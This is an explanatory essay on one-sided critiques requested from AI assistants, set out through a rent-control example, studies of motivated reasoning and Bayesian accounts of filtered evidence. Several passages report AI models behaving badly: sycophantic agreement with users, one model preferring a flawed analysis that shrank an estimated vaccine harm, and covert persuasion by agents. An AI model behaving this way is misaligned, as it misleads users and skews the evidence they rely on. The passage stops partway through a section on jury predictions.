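# How an AI assistant should respond when asked to attack only one side's claims

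## The request and three ways to answer it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude will criticise almost any text a user pastes in, such as a scientific paper, a newspaper column or a rival's budget. Users often ask because they already dislike what the text claims, and they never ask for the same criticism of claims they like. The result is a one-sided critique, which lists faults in one party's claims without examining the other party's. Psychologists have studied such selective doubt for decades. AI assistants that find the faults on request are newer, and their makers have to decide whether the assistants should simply do as the user asks.

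For example, a supporter of rent control, the legal limits that some cities put on rent increases, pastes two studies into an assistant. The first is *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, by Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019). They compared small San Francisco apartment buildings from before 1980, which a 1994 vote put under rent control, with similar newer buildings that stayed exempt. They found that the affected landlords cut the supply of rental housing by 15 percent, by selling to owner-occupiers and redeveloping. American University's *How Rent-Control Intensity Relates to Tenant Outcomes in California Cities, 2010–2019* compares 373 cities. Roughly five percentage points fewer households moved in the cities with rent control, which the supporter reads as proof that rent control protects tenants. The supporter then asks the assistant to find everything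 wrong with the San Francisco study, but not the California one.

The supporter is attacking one paper and defending another, and both papers' headline results are in line with other research. Kholodilin (2024) reviewed that research in *Rent Control* for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Twelve of 16 studies of housing supply found that rent control reduced it, and 25 of 26 studies of mobility found that tenants moved less. Each paper also has a finding that favors the other side. Diamond and colleagues found that rent control kept tenants in their homes, and the American University team linked stricter limits to higher median rents in two of its three models.

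The assistant could write the attack as asked and add nothing else. It might point out that the San Francisco study covers only small buildings in one city, and that its address records included only about 44 percent of the city's adults in 1990. It might add that the older buildings may have been due for redevelopment anyway, and that the citywide rise in rents is inferred from the lost supply rather than measured.

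Or the assistant could list the same faults and add counterpoints, which are arguments or facts on the other side that the user did not ask for. It would add that the 1994 vote divided similar buildings by when they were built, which gives the comparison some of the strength of an experiment. It might also mention that most other studies of supply have similar findings.

A third reply would list the faults and end with an asymmetry flag, a short note that the assistant has examined only one side's claims. For example, it might say, "These are faults in the San Francisco study only. I haven't gone through the California study in the same way. Shall I?" With this flag, the assistant tells the user what it has examined so far, without taking a position on rent control or the quality of either paper. Offering a counterpoint would mean joining the argument.

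### Four terms for what can go wrong

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants, not only by the aim of being accurate. The supporter wants the San Francisco study to be wrong, so "it covers only one city" feels like a refutation, while "it covers only one state" would hardly trouble them about the California study. But doubting an unwelcome study isn't always motivated reasoning. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, separates motivated reasoning from the ordinary use of prior beliefs. Someone who already has good reasons to think rent control does little harm to supply should be harder to persuade with one new paper, and may end up with the same opinion as someone who merely wants the paper to be wrong. On Yang's account, the motivated reasoner differs by continuing to search when a result is unwelcome and by changing their view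 of which method is correct depending on the result it gives.

Confirmation bias is people's tendency to seek, interpret and recall evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. For example, a month later the supporter remembers that fewer households moved in cities with rent control, but has forgotten the higher median rents in the same paper. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, uses the term mainly for selectivity that people do not notice in themselves. A lawyer building a client's case is also selective, but knowingly and as part of the job. Nickerson adds that people show the bias even on questions in which they have no stake, so it covers more than motivated reasoning. The supporter can also show it when trying to refute somebody else's hypothesis, because, as Nickerson points out, the bias then works to confirm the supporter's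 own belief that the hypothesis is false.

Disconfirmation bias is the narrower tendency to examine unwelcome arguments longer and harder than welcome ones, and so to judge them weaker. The supporter spends an evening on the San Francisco paper's data section and two minutes on the summary of the California study, then sincerely concludes that the San Francisco paper has more flaws.

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant is being sycophantic if it infers from the request which side the supporter is on and therefore calls the San Francisco study worthless. Listing the study's real faults and describing their seriousness accurately is not sycophantic, even if the list delights the supporter. The tendency is well documented. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of AI agents that argued covertly with people, cites earlier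 work in which leading models affirmed users' actions substantially more often than human respondents did.

A one-sided critique can look like sycophancy without being it. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which studies sycophancy in models that reason before answering, counts "one-sidedness" as an error in which the reasoning lists only the advantages of the chosen option, or only the drawbacks of the rejected one, and ignores the trade-off. The plain attack on the San Francisco study is one-sided in the same way. But in those cases the model was supposed to weigh a dilemma, and the supporter never asked the assistant to weigh anything. The dispute is over whether the assistant should do so unasked.

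### The user's asymmetry and the assistant's

A user can be one-sided in which questions they ask, like the supporter who wants one study examined and never the other. This is different from the assistant being one-sided in how it answers, which happens when it attacks one side's claims more willingly or more skillfully than the other's.

Researchers test assistants for this asymmetry with paired prompts, sending a model the same request from two opposing political sides and comparing the answers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for and against each side of pairs such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to attack Christianity, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined the blanket attack and offered a critique of specific doctrines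 and movements. Another model graded each pair of answers for slanted rhetoric and framing. The leading models of spring 2026 scored between 25 and 47 percent on this measure of consistency.

Other tests show better results. Fortune (2025) reported an evaluation by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. These were older models, so the comparison is loose, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the tests measure. A model can help both sides about equally and still hedge more when it writes about one of them.

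The asymmetry can also come from what a model already believes about the subject, even when the request has nothing to do with politics. Yang gave AI agents a synthetic set of 20,000 health records and asked whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers were the same in every run, but the exposure was labeled alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. Yang had built a harmful effect into the data, and a straightforward analysis recovered it. After finding that analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about one more command on average when the label was alcohol, and about four and a half when it was vaccination. It ultimately preferred a flawed analysis that shrank the estimated harm in 6 percent of the alcohol runs and 66 percent of the vaccination runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the flawed analysis under either label. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive,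 and it is clearest in this medical task. Still, the pattern resembles disconfirmation bias. An assistant that believed rent control shrinks supply might similarly go easier on the San Francisco study than on the California one, whatever the supporter wanted.

A model's inference about who is asking can also affect its answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models' answers shifted at least three times as far for an apparently conservative asker as for an apparently progressive one. A model's apparent political lean may therefore be partly an accommodation to the inferred asker.

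Suppose a company removed all of this. An opponent of rent control pastes in the same two papers and asks for everything wrong with the California study. The assistant replies, just as ably, that the study reports correlations, that city averages cannot show whether the people who stayed put lived in rent-controlled flats, and that expensive cities may be the ones that adopt strict limits. The assistant has treated the two users identically, and each leaves with a list of faults in the other side's evidence but no list of the faults in their own.

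Company standards for political even-handedness mostly cover the assistant's behaviour rather than the supporter's. Anthropic trains Claude to give different political viewpoints equal depth, engagement and rigour. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts "asymmetric coverage" as bias only when several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not requested a single-sided answer. The plain attack on the San Francisco study is not biased by that definition, because the supporter asked for it. An assistant could fully meet both standards even if the supporter never re-examines the California study.

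### Why cheap objections are a worry

Selective doubt used to be limited because finding objections to a technical paper took effort and some knowledge of the field. A supporter of rent control who knew no statistics could not have said much against the San Francisco study. An assistant can immediately supply objections to any claim.

AI systems readily produce objections when tested as scientific referees. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report on each of 15 recent, unaltered machine-learning papers. The reports contained 131 definite objections, nearly nine per paper. A checking procedure, run largely by AI models, classified only 12 of them as clearly false. So the worry does not depend on assistants making things up. Most real papers seem to have enough faults to fill a list, though the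 study did not measure how much each objection mattered.

The number of objections also depends on how the user words the request. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to judge research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, 641 of which came from papers that the conference's reviewers had rated as methodologically sound. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.4 accepted 74.6 percent of those 641. When told to default to "low soundness" unless the idea and design were clearly strong, it accepted none. The prompt required a detailed justification before each verdict, so GPT-5.4 gave reasons for all 641 rejections. GPT-5.4 was an extreme case, and Claude Opus 4.6 still accepted about two thirds under the harsher prompt. Telling a model which verdict to default to also influences it more strongly than the supporter's request does. But "find everything wrong with this"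 influences it in the same direction, and a user who receives four paragraphs of reasons can't easily tell how many the assistant would have produced for a better study.

The supporter may also mistake the list for an independent opinion. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, argues that users may treat a chatbot as corroborating their view when it has only continued their line of argument. Du offers no experiment to support this, but the supporter could plausibly tell a friend that "even the AI found six problems with it".

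### Why the request may be perfectly proper

But people often have good reason to want one side attacked, as a debater or a referee does, and a true fault remains a fault whatever the motive for finding it. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gave several leading models a published study that reported near-perfect accuracy in recognising human gestures. Every model found the same flaw. The training and test data were not independent because both included recordings of the same people, so the system could score well without having learned to recognise a stranger's gestures. This result comes from one paper with a well-known type of error, so it is only weak evidence about subtler ones. Still, the flaw would be just as real if a jealous competitor had asked for the review. The figures from Zubeldia and colleagues also support this view, since their checks found fewer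 than one objection in ten clearly false.

The same holds for rent control. If San Francisco's older buildings were due for redevelopment anyway, then the 15 percent estimate is too high, and the supporter has learned something true about it. They may also be making an isolated demand for rigor, holding the San Francisco study to a standard of proof that they would never apply to the California one. The list of faults fits either case, and the supporter still doesn't know how the California study would have fared under the same request.

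## How people choose which claims to doubt

The rent-control supporter spent an evening on the San Francisco paper and two minutes on the California study. Psychologists have found a similar pattern by timing people as they read arguments about the death penalty, gun control and abortion. Their experiments are good evidence that people examine unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones. The evidence that this makes their opinions more polarized is weaker. On social media, people's requests for AI assistants to check claims don't seem to be simply a matter of each side checking the other.

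### Reading times and refutations

Much of this research goes back to a 1979 study in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies of whether it deters murder. Each group found the study that supported its own side more convincing. To explain such judgments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed that readers take arguments they agree with more or less at face value but search their memories for material to use against arguments they disagree with. If so, arguments they disagree with should take longer to read and bring more thoughts to mind, most of them hostile. A simpler explanation is that people know more arguments for their own side, but then they should recall about as much whichever argument they read.

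The 54 students in the first experiment had filled in a questionnaire about their beliefs four to six weeks earlier. Edwards and Smith picked seven issues that divided the students, including the death penalty, hitting children, and parental consent for abortion. They wrote one short argument for each side of each issue. The argument for abolishing the death penalty was that the penalty risks sentencing innocent people to death, and the argument for keeping it was that an executed person will never commit another crime. A computer timed the reading, and the students then rated each argument's strength on a seven-point scale. Edwards and Smith told them to judge how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they agreed with it.

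On five of the seven issues, students with firm views rated the unwelcome argument roughly half as strong as the welcome one. They also spent significantly longer reading it, although each argument was a sentence or two long and took about 12 seconds to read on average. They then had three minutes per issue to write whatever came to mind about one of the conclusions. On the same five issues, students who rejected a conclusion wrote significantly more refutations of it than students who accepted it.

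The two exceptions were death sentences for murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. The students said they knew less about these two than about any of the others, and Edwards and Smith suspect that they didn't care enough to argue back. Disagreement alone may not trigger the bias. Moderate views may still do so, since among students without firm opinions, the strength ratings leaned towards their own side for all 14 arguments, although only a few of these correlations were statistically significant.

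The second experiment tested the effect of emotion on 85 students at Brown University. Edwards and Smith chose students with middling scores on a test of facts about the death penalty, so that differences in knowledge could not explain much, and gave them all the same argument for abolition. Students who favoured the death penalty listed 5.2 thoughts on average, about four of them refutations. Students who opposed it listed 3.5, only about one of them a refutation. Among supporters of the death penalty, those with strong feelings wrote more refutations than the calmer ones, whose opinions were just as extreme.

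The emotional students also repeated themselves more. The instructions asked for distinct thoughts, but students often reworded a point and listed it again. In the first experiment, for example, one student defending adoption by gay couples wrote that they could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much monitoring and financial support. So counting the objections in a long list can overstate how many ideas it contains.

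Edwards and Smith think some of this is rational. Looking for a fallacy takes effort, and the search is more likely to succeed when the reader has good reason to think the conclusion false. Scientists similarly recheck their procedure after a failed experiment but not after a successful one. Edwards and Smith add that this defence works only if people formed their original beliefs sensibly, and they doubt that people always do so on subjects like abortion. The defence also can't excuse counting a repeated point twice.

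The defence also depends on how much effort the search takes, and an AI assistant reduces that effort. A supporter of rent control could reasonably skip the California study if going through it would take a second evening. Saving effort is a much weaker excuse if they only have to paste the study into the same chat window.

### Choosing what to read

Edwards and Smith chose what their students read, but outside a laboratory people also choose their sources. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) tested both which sources people choose and which claims they doubt. They thought many earlier experiments had used arguments too bland to provoke anyone, so they took theirs from political parties and campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun control, and edited them to similar length and difficulty.

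The participants were politics students at Stony Brook University, 126 in the first study and 136 in a second, nearly identical one. Half of them judged arguments about gun control and chose their own reading about affirmative action, and the other half did the reverse. Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked the students to be fair and told them to set their feelings aside. The students were also told they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which should have given them a reason to understand both sides.

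In the judging task, each student rated four arguments for a policy and four against it, from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge compared these ratings with the student's earlier opinion of the policy. Opinion alone accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the variation in how far students rated one side's arguments above the other's. Among the third of students who scored highest on a test of political knowledge, it accounted for 32 to 54 percent. The least knowledgeable third showed no reliable bias in three of the four comparisons, but on gun control in the first study they were about as biased as the most knowledgeable. Each of these thirds contained only about 20 students, so the percentages are imprecise.

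As a whole group, students spent only one or two seconds longer reading arguments they disagreed with, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions spent four to seven seconds (25 to 50 percent) longer on those arguments. Students with little knowledge and weak opinions spent longer on the arguments they agreed with.

In the second study, Taber and Lodge also asked the students what they had been thinking. Unwelcome arguments prompted far more thoughts than welcome ones, and almost all of these were attacks. The students sometimes brought up a new fact or criticised the evidence, but often they said only that they disliked the argument or its conclusion, even though they had been asked what made the arguments weak or strong.

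In the reading task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments on a computer screen, each labelled with the group it came from. The most knowledgeable students chose arguments from groups on their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control, for example, typically opened six arguments from the NRA or the Republican Party and two from the other side. Among the least knowledgeable students, opinion did not reliably predict which arguments they opened.

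These students mostly avoided the other side's arguments, while the rent-control supporter seeks one out to attack it. The supporter's request is closer to what the students did when they faced an unwelcome argument.

Taber and Lodge had expected knowledgeable people to be more biased because they can think of more objections to arguments they dislike. They doubt that the less knowledgeable students were any more fair-minded, and think these students just lacked the motivation and ability to defend their opinions. An AI assistant can supply the ability, and someone who asks it for everything wrong with a paper probably already has the motivation. So the bias that Taber and Lodge found mainly in well-informed students could spread to people who couldn't think of many objections on their own. Their experiments didn't involve AI assistants, so they can't establish whether this happens.

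### Whether opinions move apart

Taber and Lodge also tested for polarisation, in which people on opposite sides become more extreme after reading a balanced set of arguments. Earlier evidence for it was poor. Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked people whether their views had become more extreme, instead of measuring the views before and after, and several later studies that did measure them found no polarisation.

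Taber and Lodge asked the same six questions about each policy before and after the task, and calculated the slope relating the second set of answers to the first. A slope of 1 means the distance between supporters and opponents stayed the same, while a slope of 1.27 means opinions ended up about 27 percent more extreme.

| Task and issue | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third | Weakest opinions | Strongest opinions |
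|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging arguments, affirmative action | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Judging arguments, gun control | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| Choosing arguments, affirmative action | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Choosing arguments, gun control | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.18 |

Students polarised most if they were knowledgeable, had strong opinions, or had been the most biased in their ratings and choices. Students who treated the two sides more evenly did not polarise. This last result matters most for Taber and Lodge's theory because it links unequal scrutiny to the change in opinion.

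The evidence is weaker than the table may suggest. Each figure comes from only about 40 students. For knowledgeable students and those with strong opinions, the results on affirmative action were significant at the usual 5 percent level. None of the four results on gun control were, though three were significant at the looser 10 percent level. The design also had no group that answered the questions twice without reading anything in between, so some opinions might have hardened anyway.

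Druckman (2012), in *The Politics of Motivation*, accepts that Taber and Lodge's experiments were sound but argues that they may greatly overstate how common motivated reasoning is in ordinary politics. The design partly supports him. Taber and Lodge chose contentious issues and provocative arguments, and even then the students who knew or cared least showed little bias. Most people know and care little about most policies. But Taber and Lodge also kept urging the students to be fair, which few people hear before reading the news, so the experiments could also understate the bias of people who do care.

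In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) tested for backlash, a more extreme reaction in which evidence against a view makes people hold it more firmly. They found no evidence of it in three survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty.

This doesn't quite contradict Taber and Lodge, because opinions can polarise without any backlash. A supporter of gun control who moves two points towards a friendly argument and one point back towards a hostile one has responded to both in the right direction, but still ends up more extreme. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes something similar in the 1979 death-penalty study. After reading only one of the two studies they were given, supporters and opponents generally moved the same way, but by different amounts. The groups had moved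 in opposite directions only once they had read both.

Taber and two colleagues studied polarisation again in 2009, using eight issues, including the legalisation of marijuana. According to Jern and colleagues, people with strong opinions again moved apart after reading opposing arguments, but people with weak opinions did not. This is some evidence that the first result wasn't a fluke, though some of the same researchers worked on both studies.

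### When moving apart is reasonable

Opinions can move apart without anyone reasoning badly. Jern and colleagues show that two people can read the same evidence, follow the rules of probability exactly, and disagree more than before if they differ in some background belief that affects what the evidence means.

In one of their examples, Alice thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the death penalty deters murder, and an 80 percent chance that the experts disagree with her. Bob thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that it deters murder, and he also expects the experts to disagree with him. Both assume that if the experts are right, a study reaches the correct result nine times in ten, and that if the experts are wrong, their bias makes each study no more accurate than a coin toss. Alice and Bob then read two studies with opposite results.

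Two studies will contradict each other 18 percent of the time if the experts are right and 50 percent of the time if the experts are wrong. So the contradiction is a sign that the experts are wrong. Alice takes this as support for deterrence, and Bob takes it as evidence against deterrence. On these assumptions, Alice's confidence in deterrence rises from 80 to about 88 percent, and Bob's falls from 20 to about 12.

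Alice estimates that two contradictory studies are about 1.8 times as probable if the death penalty deters murder as if it doesn't, and Bob estimates the reverse. The rent-control supporter could make a similar argument if they believed that economists were prejudiced against rent control, but the argument would be only as good as that belief.

Jern and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They asked 417 people online to diagnose a patient using a chart of how common four invented diseases were. The participants then saw two contradictory test results and said whether they had become more or less sure of their diagnosis. In one version, the chart gave them good reason to dismiss one result as an error and become more confident. When the experimenters also pointed out that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43 percent became more confident, compared with 22 percent in a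 version where the results cancelled out.

Without that reminder, the most common response was to become less confident, although the chart still justified more confidence. Jern and colleagues call their results "qualified support" for the theory. The participants had no stake in the invented diseases, so the experiment provides little evidence about what students do when they feel strongly about guns.

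In one of the two tasks in Taber and Lodge's study, participants chose their own arguments and so didn't all see the same evidence. Jern and colleagues leave the study out of their analysis for that reason. But in the other task, everyone rated the same eight arguments, and the knowledgeable students' views still moved further apart. Reasoning like Alice's and Bob's might explain some of that. It's harder to see how it would explain the students who listed nothing but their dislike of a conclusion.

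The evidence for unequal scrutiny holds up better against these objections than the evidence for polarisation. Two research teams found unequal scrutiny in ratings, listed thoughts and reading times, and Jern and colleagues dispute only how to interpret it. Polarisation seems to be real in some groups, mainly among people with strong opinions, but the effect is less certain and can have a reasonable explanation. The case for telling users that they have examined only one side therefore shouldn't depend on whether they would otherwise grow more extreme, because someone whose opinion never changes can still be wrong about which of two studies is better.

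### What people ask Grok to check

On X, users can tag an AI assistant under a post and ask whether the post is true. Most tag Grok, made by xAI, but Perplexity also has an assistant there. The questions are public, so researchers can use them to study what people doubt outside the laboratory. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied English-language requests for fact-checks made between February and September 2025. They counted 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026).

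Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to request checks of posts by Republicans than of posts by Democrats. If people mainly doubted their opponents, Republicans would have asked more about Democrats' posts.

Republicans may have asked about their own side's posts because those posts looked doubtful. Both assistants rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had done in earlier research. Republicans may also have seen more of these posts, since people tend to follow accounts they agree with. Or they may have hoped the assistant would confirm a post, so that they could show the verdict to everyone in the thread. People can ask "Is this true?" to get support for a claim as easily as to express doubt about it.

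The choice of assistant was more clearly partisan. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. This resembles Taber and Lodge's reading task, except that users were choosing which assistant would judge the claim. The choice could also affect the answer, since the two assistants agreed on only 52.6 percent of the posts they both rated. On 13.6 percent of those posts, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

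Volunteer fact-checkers on the same platform behaved much more like partisans. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, studied Birdwatch, the pilot version of X's Community Notes, where volunteers wrote notes about whether posts were misleading and rated one another's notes. Volunteers were more likely to write negative notes about posts from the other party's supporters and to rate those supporters' notes as unhelpful. The volunteers' politics predicted these judgments far better than the content of the posts or notes did.

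Part of the contrast is probably due to the two groups doing different things. A Birdwatch volunteer who called a post misleading had already reached a verdict, while a user who asks Grok whether a post is true leaves the verdict open, at least formally. The request "Find everything wrong with this study" is closer to the Birdwatch note because it presupposes that something is wrong. Users may therefore be less even-handed when they ask for a one-sided critique than the Grok records suggest.

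Records of Grok's wider use suggest that some requests are of that more combative kind. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) had an AI model sort 169,137 prompts from the spring of 2025 by purpose. It classed 17.8 percent as attempts to verify something and another 12.5 percent as debate, which includes challenging a view, seeking arguments for one's own, and asking questions like "Who is right?" The debate category is too broad to show how many people wanted one side attacked.

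Even a question that sounds open may not be sincere. Wack and Warren examined nearly 48,000 requests for verification from early 2026, and an AI model classified about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no real question. Some users were tagging Grok to mock the post's author.

Wack and Warren mainly wanted to know how often people doubt true claims. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 questioned posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true. Excluding insincere requests raised the figure to 53.2 percent. Grok's verdicts are sometimes wrong, but Perplexity's model agreed with about four in five of them in a sample that Wack and Warren checked. People who question a post on X therefore seem about as likely to pick an accurate one as an inaccurate one.

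Someone who doubts an accurate post gets little help from Community Notes, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending the questioned posts, but the system had no way to show them to readers.

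## What a one-sided attack is worth as evidence

The rent-control supporter now has a list of faults in the San Francisco study and must decide how much less to believe it. That depends on how often the assistant would have written an equally damaging list about a study whose conclusion is right. If the assistant nearly always would, the list should hardly change the supporter's opinion of the study. In experiments, though, many people lean towards the side they have heard, even when they know another side exists.

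### A critic that can attack almost anything

Suppose a reader picks a claim at random from 200 published claims, 100 of them true and 100 false, and asks an assistant to attack it. Before seeing the attack, the reader should think the claim 50 percent likely to be false. If the assistant can write a convincing attack on 95 of the false claims and 80 of the true ones, then 95 of the 175 convincing attacks, or about 54 percent, are on false claims. (All rates used with this example are illustrative.) A convincing attack should therefore raise the reader's belief that the claim is false from 50 percent to only about 54 percent.

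Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in response to evidence, extends this to any starting belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that the claim is false, after the attack = odds before the attack × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true. Here it is 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.19 to 1, or the same 54 percent. A supporter who already thought the San Francisco study was 80 percent likely to be wrong would start with odds of 4 to 1 and should end up at about 83 percent.

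A reader who is impressed by the attack may give it far more weight than it deserves. If they react as though convincing attacks were four times as common on false claims as on true ones, they will go from 50 percent sure that the claim is false to 80 percent. This can happen even if every sentence in the attack is accurate, because the reader underestimates how easily the assistant can make a true claim look bad.

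Even an attack written on request is some evidence against a claim. The blogger dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that many false conclusions are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing argument is some evidence that its conclusion is true. The more persuasive the critic, the weaker this evidence is. Suppose a less persuasive critic could write a convincing attack on only 50 of the false claims and 10 of the true ones. The likelihood ratio would be 5, and a convincing attack from this critic should raise the reader's confidence that a claim is false from 50 percent to 83 percent. The supporter's difficulty in finding objections used to be informative in this way, but much of that information is lost when an assistant can argue fluently against nearly anything.

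All this applies to a reader who can judge only how convincing the attack sounds. A reader who understands a particular fault can estimate a likelihood ratio for that fault alone. "It covers only one city" is true of many good studies, so its ratio is close to 1. Overlap between training and test data, as in the gesture-recognition study, should be much rarer in studies with correct results, so that one fault can matter more than a page of faults like the first.

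### A critic that can find nothing wrong

Now suppose the assistant can also report "no serious fault", and calls a fault fatal only if it would overturn the conclusion. It reports a fatal fault in 60 of the 100 false claims and, mistakenly, in 5 of the 100 true ones. Of the 65 claims with a reported fatal fault, 60 are false, so that report should raise a reader's estimate of the chance that a claim is false from 50 to 92 percent. Of the 135 claims reported to have no serious fault, 40 are false, so that report should lower the estimate from 50 to 30 percent.

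| Assistant's report | Out of 100 false claims | Out of 100 true claims | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the claim is false, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing attack | 95 | 80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| No convincing attack | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Fatal fault | 60 | 5 | 12 | 92% |
| No serious fault | 40 | 95 | 0.42 | 30% |

When an assistant that can attack almost any claim fails to attack one convincingly, that failure is fairly good evidence for the claim. This case, shown in the second row, is easy to overlook.

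A reader who uses the stricter critic will see a fatal fault 65 times in 200 and a clean report 135 times. Their average belief afterwards is (65 × 92.3 + 135 × 29.6) ÷ 200 = 50 percent, the same as before. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains the general rule, which follows from the laws of probability. A person's average belief after seeing the evidence, weighted by how probable they think each result is, must equal their belief beforehand. So the supporter could keep submitting only their opponents' studies to this critic without becoming biased against the opponents, provided they took the clean reports as seriously as the fatal faults.

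The practice could even make a biased supporter fairer. Suppose they are 80 percent sure that each opposing study is wrong, when only half are. If they use the stricter critic and apply Bayes' rule to every report, their average confidence that a study is wrong will fall to about 74 percent.

Ignoring the clean reports biases the supporter. If they move to 92 percent after each fatal fault but stay at 50 percent after each clean report, their average belief rises to about 64 percent, although half the studies are right.

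People can also discard clean reports by asking again, much as Yang's motivated reasoner keeps searching after an unwelcome result. Suppose the supporter makes the request up to ten times and stops at the first fatal fault. If the attempts are independent, the critic will report a fatal fault in about 40 percent of true claims and practically all false ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 12 to about 2.5, so the supporter should be 71 percent sure that the study is wrong. If they consider only the last answer, they will be 92 percent sure. Repeated answers from one model tend to be similar, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

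In other cases, the critic would object whether or not the claim was true. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a German priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. An accusation that is equally likely whether the accused is guilty or innocent has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is not evidence of guilt. GPT-5.4 had the same problem when it rejected every sound proposal under SoundnessBench's harsher prompt. It could not have rejected unsound proposals more often, so its rejection was not evidence against a proposal.

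An assistant asked to "find everything wrong with this study" can rarely answer that nothing is wrong, since even an excellent study has some limitations. If the assistant rates how serious each fault is and finds none serious, its answer can still be some evidence that the study is sound, though a user who only counts the faults will miss this.

Examining only one side has a separate drawback, even for someone who reasons perfectly about the results. Suppose the supporter is 80 percent sure of each study on their own side, and 20 in every 100 are in fact wrong. The stricter critic would find a fatal fault in 12 of those 20, and would wrongly report one in 4 of the 80 correct studies. If the supporter followed its reports, they would make 12 mistakes instead of 20, by accepting the 8 wrong studies it missed and rejecting the 4 correct ones. If they never submit these studies, all 20 mistakes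 remain. The supporter makes things worse if they also treat an unexamined study as one that has passed.

### Faults chosen to point one way

A one-sided attack usually lists several faults, but a reader can't simply multiply together the evidence from each, because the assistant searched the whole paper for faults and left out whatever counted in its favour. The list is filtered evidence, which means evidence chosen because it points one way. Suppose it contains six faults, each 1.5 times as common in studies with wrong conclusions as in studies with right ones. Multiplying the six ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 11, enough to raise the probability that the conclusion is wrong from 50 percent to 92 percent. That calculation would be correct if someone had chosen six independent checks in advance and the study had failed all of them.

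In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. They might mention that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. The stamp is real evidence, but if the arguer has enough such signs to choose from, a buyer who simply adds up the ones mentioned can be led to almost any conclusion. A buyer who can inspect the box can avoid this problem by counting the signs for and against a diamond.

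A buyer who can't check whether there is a diamond has to compare the arguer's case with the case they would have expected. One commenter on the essay says the buyer should stay at 50 percent if the case is about as good as a skilled arguer could make from evenly balanced evidence. A better case should raise the buyer's belief that there is a diamond, and a worse one should lower it.

By this standard, "even the AI found six problems with it" may be weak evidence against the study. GPT-5.5 raised an average of nearly nine objections to each machine-learning paper that Zubeldia and colleagues gave it. The comparison is loose, because this study is about housing economics and the supporter worded the request differently. But six objections would be meaningful evidence only if most similar studies got fewer.

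Yudkowsky adds in the comments that the end of the case is also evidence. The buyer's belief should rise with each point and then drop when the arguer stops, because the buyer now knows there are no more points. If an assistant that has searched thoroughly ends its list with "the study covers only small buildings", the supporter can infer that it found no error in the calculations, though this isn't on the list.

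### Predicting a jury's vote from one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested whether people allow for a side they haven't heard in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. They wrote short summaries of six legal disputes based on real cases. In one, a union representative insisted on talking to a drugstore's employees on the shop floor, as he had done for three years. The manager had him arrested for trespassing, and the representative sued for false arrest.

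Some students acted as jurors, reading both sides' arguments and voting individually. Others read a neutral background summary, either alone or with one side's arguments, and predicted how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff (or for the prosecution in criminal cases and the mother in custody cases).

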